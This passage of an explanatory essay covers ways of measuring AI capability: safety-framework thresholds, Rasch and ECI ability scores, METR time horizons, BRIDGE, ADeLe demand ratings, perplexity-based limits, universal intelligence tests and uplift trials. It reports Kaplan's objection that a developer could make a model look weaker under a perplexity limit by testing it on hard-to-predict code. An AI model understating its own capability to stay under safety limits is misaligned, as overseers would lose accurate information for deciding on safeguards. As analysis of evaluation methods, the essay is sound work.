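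Human reference points also last longer than tests. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before models approached these levels, so that it could recognise progress and plan its response. No benchmark from that year would still distinguish between the leading models. Anthropic stopped naming fixed tests in its policy in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A threshold such as "help a person with a science degree to make a known weapon" is still clear enough, even though the tests for it have changed several times.

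This defence works for the threshold but not for the test. A developer can reasonably decide that replacing a rare specialist would be dangerous, and then wrongly conclude that its model can't replace one because the model fails tasks that the specialist finds easy. Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake in the trial with novices by measuring the outcome that a novice threshold describes. No developer can run such an experiment for the most dangerous tasks, so developers have to rely partly on inference from other tasks.

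Human reference points also shift as people come to rely on AI. If every specialist uses a model, matching "a specialist" gets harder each year, and a model could fall further below its developer's threshold without being any less dangerous. For novel weapons, Anthropic avoids this by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI refers to the pace of research in 2024. These fixed dates keep the thresholds stable, but the comparison becomes harder to make as fewer people work the way they did in those years.

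## Can AI ability be measured without comparing it with people?

People make most decisions about AI in human terms. A manager choosing between an agent and a contractor wants to know how much of the contractor's work the agent can do. A government worried about unemployment counts jobs, and AI developers' safety frameworks refer to novices, specialists and research staff. Someone has to translate any other measure into these terms before it can inform such decisions.

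Human units also allow comparisons between tests that have nothing else in common. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether 60% on a cybersecurity test is better than 40% on a mathematics test, because each percentage depends on which tasks the designers chose. If the scores correspond to tasks that take people two hours and ten hours, a comparison is possible, provided that human time predicts AI success on both tests.

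Nguyen and Fithian call this practice capability anchoring, tying an abstract score to an outside quantity that readers understand. An older example is the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability. The outside quantity doesn't have to be human time, and they suspect something else would work better for robots. Anchoring is also separate from measuring. A tester can first rank AI systems by ability using AI results alone, then decide whether to label the scale in hours.

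### Ability scores from AI results

Item response theory does the first step. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each AI system $j$ has an ability $a_j$ and each task $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the system completes the task. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, so the chance rises from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%.

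A computer searches for the system abilities and task difficulties that best explain which systems passed which tasks. The systems don't all have to attempt the same tasks. A system that passes half of a set of tasks that most others fail gets a higher score than one that passes half of a set that most others pass.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a two-parameter version to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

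$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. If two benchmarks have a difficulty of 140 and slopes of 0.1 and 0.2, systems with capabilities of 130 and 150 would score 27% and 73% on the first, and 12% and 88% on the second. The index can connect a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

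Epoch AI built a similar scale for mathematics from models' answers to individual questions. METR also has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues included in their November 2026 update.

These indices don't show how good a score is. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 an ECI of 2.7 and later changed the scale, which made the score 150, but a manager couldn't learn from either number what GPT-5 can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. The index correctly placed those two ahead of the rest, but Epoch AI had to compare them with its staff to learn whether they were good enough.

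A single ability score also hides how uneven a system's abilities are. Two systems can have the same ECI even though one is better at programming and the other at reading diagrams. If half of next year's new benchmarks test programming, the first system will probably get a higher ECI than the second without having improved.

### Why a ten-point gain has no fixed size

People read ability scores as if equal gains in score were equal amounts of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled depends on this assumption, which the data don't guarantee.

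Part of the arbitrariness is harmless. A tester can add a constant to every score or change the size of the unit, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a gain that was twice as large as another stays twice as large. But a tester can also change the scale in ways that stretch some gains more than others. Define $A_j = e^{a_j}$ and $D_i = e^{d_i}$. The Rasch model then becomes

$$p_{ij} = \frac{A_j}{A_j + D_i}$$

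This makes exactly the same prediction for every system on every task, but the gaps between the systems look different:

| System | Ability on the first scale ($a$) | Ability on the second scale ($A$) | Chance of success on a task with $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Y | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Z | 2 | 7.4 | 73% |

Progress from X to Y equals progress from Y to Z on the first scale, but on the second the later gain is 2.7 times as large. If a company released the three systems a year apart, its progress would be steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second, and no test result could show which description is correct.

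The first scale's unit has a consistent meaning, since one unit always raises the log-odds of success by the same amount, but users may not value equal increases equally. One unit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, and one of 98% to 99.3%. A user who can check each answer may care only about the first improvement, while one who runs an agent unsupervised may care only about the second. In the two-parameter model, even the increase in log-odds varies, because the same gain in ability raises them by more on some benchmarks than on others.

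Any such change of scale preserves the order of the systems, but it may change whether progress appears to be accelerating. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, it first took the logarithm of METR's time horizons so that progress would follow a roughly straight line. This choice is sensible, but it affects the answer, because horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years show steady progress on a logarithmic scale and accelerating progress in hours.

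### The match between ability scores and METR's horizons

Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their second model and converted them to minutes with the formula

$$h_j = 2^{\,u + v a_j}$$

They chose the two constants $u$ and $v$ to fit METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The converted scores were almost identical to METR's figures, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect match). These scores were visibly closer to METR's figures than the time horizons from the same model, which account for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

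METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. If that were exactly true, the logarithm of a time horizon would be an ability score in other units. The real relationship bends, but only over part of the range, and an ability score depends on a system's results on all the tasks. METR's method therefore estimates ability well even where it converts ability into minutes poorly. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have accidentally estimated a different quantity. They argue that if the relationship does bend, the result shouldn't be called a time horizon, though it may still be a valuable measure of ability.

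This suggests that METR's chart depends less on human time than its vertical axis implies. AI results alone could give the order of the systems and their relative spacing on a logarithmic scale. Human times are needed to label that scale in minutes and to fix $v$, the number of doublings a given gain in ability is worth, so the doubling time still depends on people. But if every human time were too long by the same factor, only $u$ would change. This would shift the horizons without changing the doubling times, much as ErnestScribbler found.

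The match is weaker evidence than it appears from the 0.996 figure. METR's horizons range from seconds to many hours, and over such a wide range two measures can agree almost perfectly overall yet differ noticeably on two neighbouring systems. The model behind the scores also used human times to estimate task difficulty. It is somewhat reassuring that when Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities and difficulties first and added human times only afterwards, the predictions were nearly as good. They stress that the match would have disappeared if the relationship had been more curved, so it may not hold for other kinds of task.

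### Converting AI difficulty into human time

If human time mostly labels the scale, a tester might label it once and then stop timing people. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, attempt this. They fitted a two-parameter model to AI results on several benchmarks together, which gave every task a difficulty $b$. METR's 170 original tasks also had human times $h$, so they fitted a straight line between the two:

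$$\ln h = c + m\,b$$

The line explained 81% of the variation in log human time, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The line makes it possible to estimate a human time for any task that enough AI systems have attempted, even if no person has tried it. For example, a task three units harder than a typical one-hour task would get an estimate of about 11.5 hours.

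Liu and colleagues applied the conversion to real software bugs, machine-learning competitions, office tasks and cybersecurity challenges. They estimated that the length of task the best models could complete doubled about every six months, close to METR's original figure of about seven. They overstate this result when they call it independent support for METR's trend, because the conversion from difficulty to hours is based on METR's human times, and any systematic error in those times carries over to their estimate.

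Estimates for single tasks are also rough. Suppose the time people need varies across tasks with a standard deviation of four doublings. A line that explains 81% of the variation would still leave a typical error of about 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.3. A task estimated at one hour might well take a person 18 minutes or more than three hours. That error may be acceptable for measuring a trend over hundreds of tasks, but not for deciding whether one task is beyond a novice.

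The larger problem is that the method assumes people and AI systems find the same things hard, an assumption a tester would want to check. BRIDGE would assign a long human time to closing a moving advertisement, which a person does in a second, and a short human time to searching a million lines of logs. The conversion is safest for tasks similar to those in METR's suite, where the link between human time and AI difficulty is already known to be strong.

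It also doesn't work for the tasks where it would help most. Liu and colleagues left out the cybersecurity challenges that no model had solved, because when every system fails, the results don't show whether a task is slightly too hard or impossible. Month-long projects, which are the most expensive to time, will have the same problem until some systems complete them.

### Rating the demands of each task

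An ability score doesn't show what about a task caused a system to fail. Some of the researchers behind the 2024 *Nature* study of errors on easy questions have proposed a method that tries to explain failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a written guide to rate how much each question demands, from 0 to 5, on 18 scales, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. They had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and called the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

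A question about a company's tax bill might get a 4 for specialised knowledge, a 3 for quantitative reasoning and a 1 for attention. A tester then measures how a system's success rate falls as each demand rises, and defines its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a profile of abilities instead of a single score. A system that handles level 4 reasoning but only level 2 knowledge will probably fail the tax question, though supplying the relevant law might help.

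The ratings also show that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required a lot of specialised knowledge. A predictor based on the ratings was about 88% accurate at predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer a question correctly. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, always predicting success will also be right 80% of the time.

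ADeLe needs no human test-takers, but people chose the 18 demands and wrote the descriptions of the levels. Which knowledge counts as "advanced" presumably depends on how long people take to acquire it. A demand that people never notice, such as clicking a button that has moved since the last screenshot, is unlikely to be on the list. Researchers can add a scale once somebody discovers such a failure, so this weakness is easier to fix than a bad conversion into hours. But a step from level 1 to level 2 isn't necessarily equal to a step from level 4 to level 5, so a profile can't show how fast a system is improving either.

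### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and requires no tasks at all. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the model's loss. If the model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of one half, one quarter and one, its perplexity would be 2, the same as if it had split the probability equally between two tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

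In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI companies' many techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki concluded that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, models were beginning to solve open problems in mathematics.

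The probability the model typically gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. The effect of this improvement grows with the length of the text because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A model with the lower loss gives a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model with the higher loss gives it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure. A company could cross each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. In Pachocki's version, companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

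Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a company with a lot of it would report a lower loss for an equally good model. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a company that wanted to stay within a limit could make its model look worse than it is by testing it on code that is unusually hard to predict.

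Kaplan's most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what models learn after this first stage of training. The Rupture Brief reports his comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, whose losses were both close to 0.904. They scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1's later training had made it much more capable. Kaplan warns that if a limit applied only to the first stage, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The index has no fixed unit, so nobody can say how large a gap of 15.5 points is, but Kaplan's argument depends only on which model scored higher. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals, though perplexity could still be a useful indication of how much later training has to build on.

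Measuring perplexity involves no comparison with people, but choosing a limit for it does. A loss of 0.76 doesn't show how capable a model is until someone observes that models at that level solve problems that mathematicians couldn't.

### Tests for any agent at any speed

A more radical approach defines intelligence without mentioning people, language or any particular task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

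$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves the weight. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, whatever the agent is made of.

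Nobody can calculate this score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A language that can describe chess in a very short program gives chess far more weight, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. The definition ignores speed, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years before each move can score as well as one that answers at once.

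Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the idea into a usable test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They replaced $K$ with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate and that also counts how long an environment takes to run. Their test draws a sample of environments, starting with very simple ones and very short times to act. When the test-taker does well, the environments become more complex, and the pace also adapts. They balance the rewards so that random actions earn nothing on average. A tester can stop at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. They called this an anytime test and intended it for people, animals and machines, whether slow or fast.

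*Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera et al., 2011) reports an early trial in which people and Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error, scored about the same on a simplified intelligence test. Since hardly anyone believes Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, the test had evidently missed most of what people are good at. Its small abstract environments contained no language, physical objects or other people, so the human participants could use almost nothing they had learned in their lives.

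People who test AI systems usually want to know how those systems will perform in this world, among people, and language models owe most of their usefulness to what they have learned from human writing. A test that removes this knowledge would treat a language model and a bat impartially, but it would give a hospital very little help in deciding whether to use the model. A strict universalist could still say that such a test is fair, and that rewarding knowledge of the human world would be anthropocentric bias. That view is defensible as a definition of intelligence in general.

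### Measuring what AI adds to human work

Another approach is to measure how much more people achieve with one AI system than with another, or with none. This doesn't use people as the standard an AI system has to match, so the result can be valid even if quite different things are difficult for people and for AI systems.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

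The result is still in human hours, but these are hours people spent on the task with the AI, so nobody has to assume that a longer task is harder for the model. The random assignment also avoids a problem that undermined METR's trials of developers working with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its data were probably missing the most active AI users, mainly because developers had come to expect so much from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. In the pilot, every participant had a capable model, so keen users had less reason to stay away.

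The pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, speeding up a script, where a program can measure the result. A model could be much better at that than at planning experiments. Repeating the pilot for each new model would give a chain of comparisons, in which two successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would multiply to about 3.2 times. But this works only until the script can't be made any faster.

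A fixed task also can't show what people choose to do once they have better AI. METR distinguishes AI's effects on old tasks, new tasks and the value of the work, and shows that they can be very different. Suppose a researcher used to make two charts a week by hand, at two hours each. With AI, a chart takes six minutes, so the researcher makes 40 and still spends four hours on charts. Each chart takes a twentieth of the time, but the extra 38 may add little to the research. In May, METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about speed and about value, which it defined as what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median change in value reported by the 349 respondents was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

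Output counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues from this figure in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone plausibly make the company's researchers more than twice as productive, under standard economic assumptions. The eightfold rise in code therefore supports a much smaller claim about productivity, and that claim depends on the economic model used.

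AI ability can be measured in money instead of hours. METR's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes, is the level of spending at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than people for the same improvement. METR tested it on a speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve a highly optimised entry, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

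This unit lets a tester compare a slow, cheap agent with a fast, expensive one. It also includes the cost of failed ideas, on which people spent most of their time. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the result depends on wages as well as on AI. If engineers charged $75 an hour, the human cost of each 1% gain would halve, and every agent would look worse by comparison, even if its performance stayed the same.
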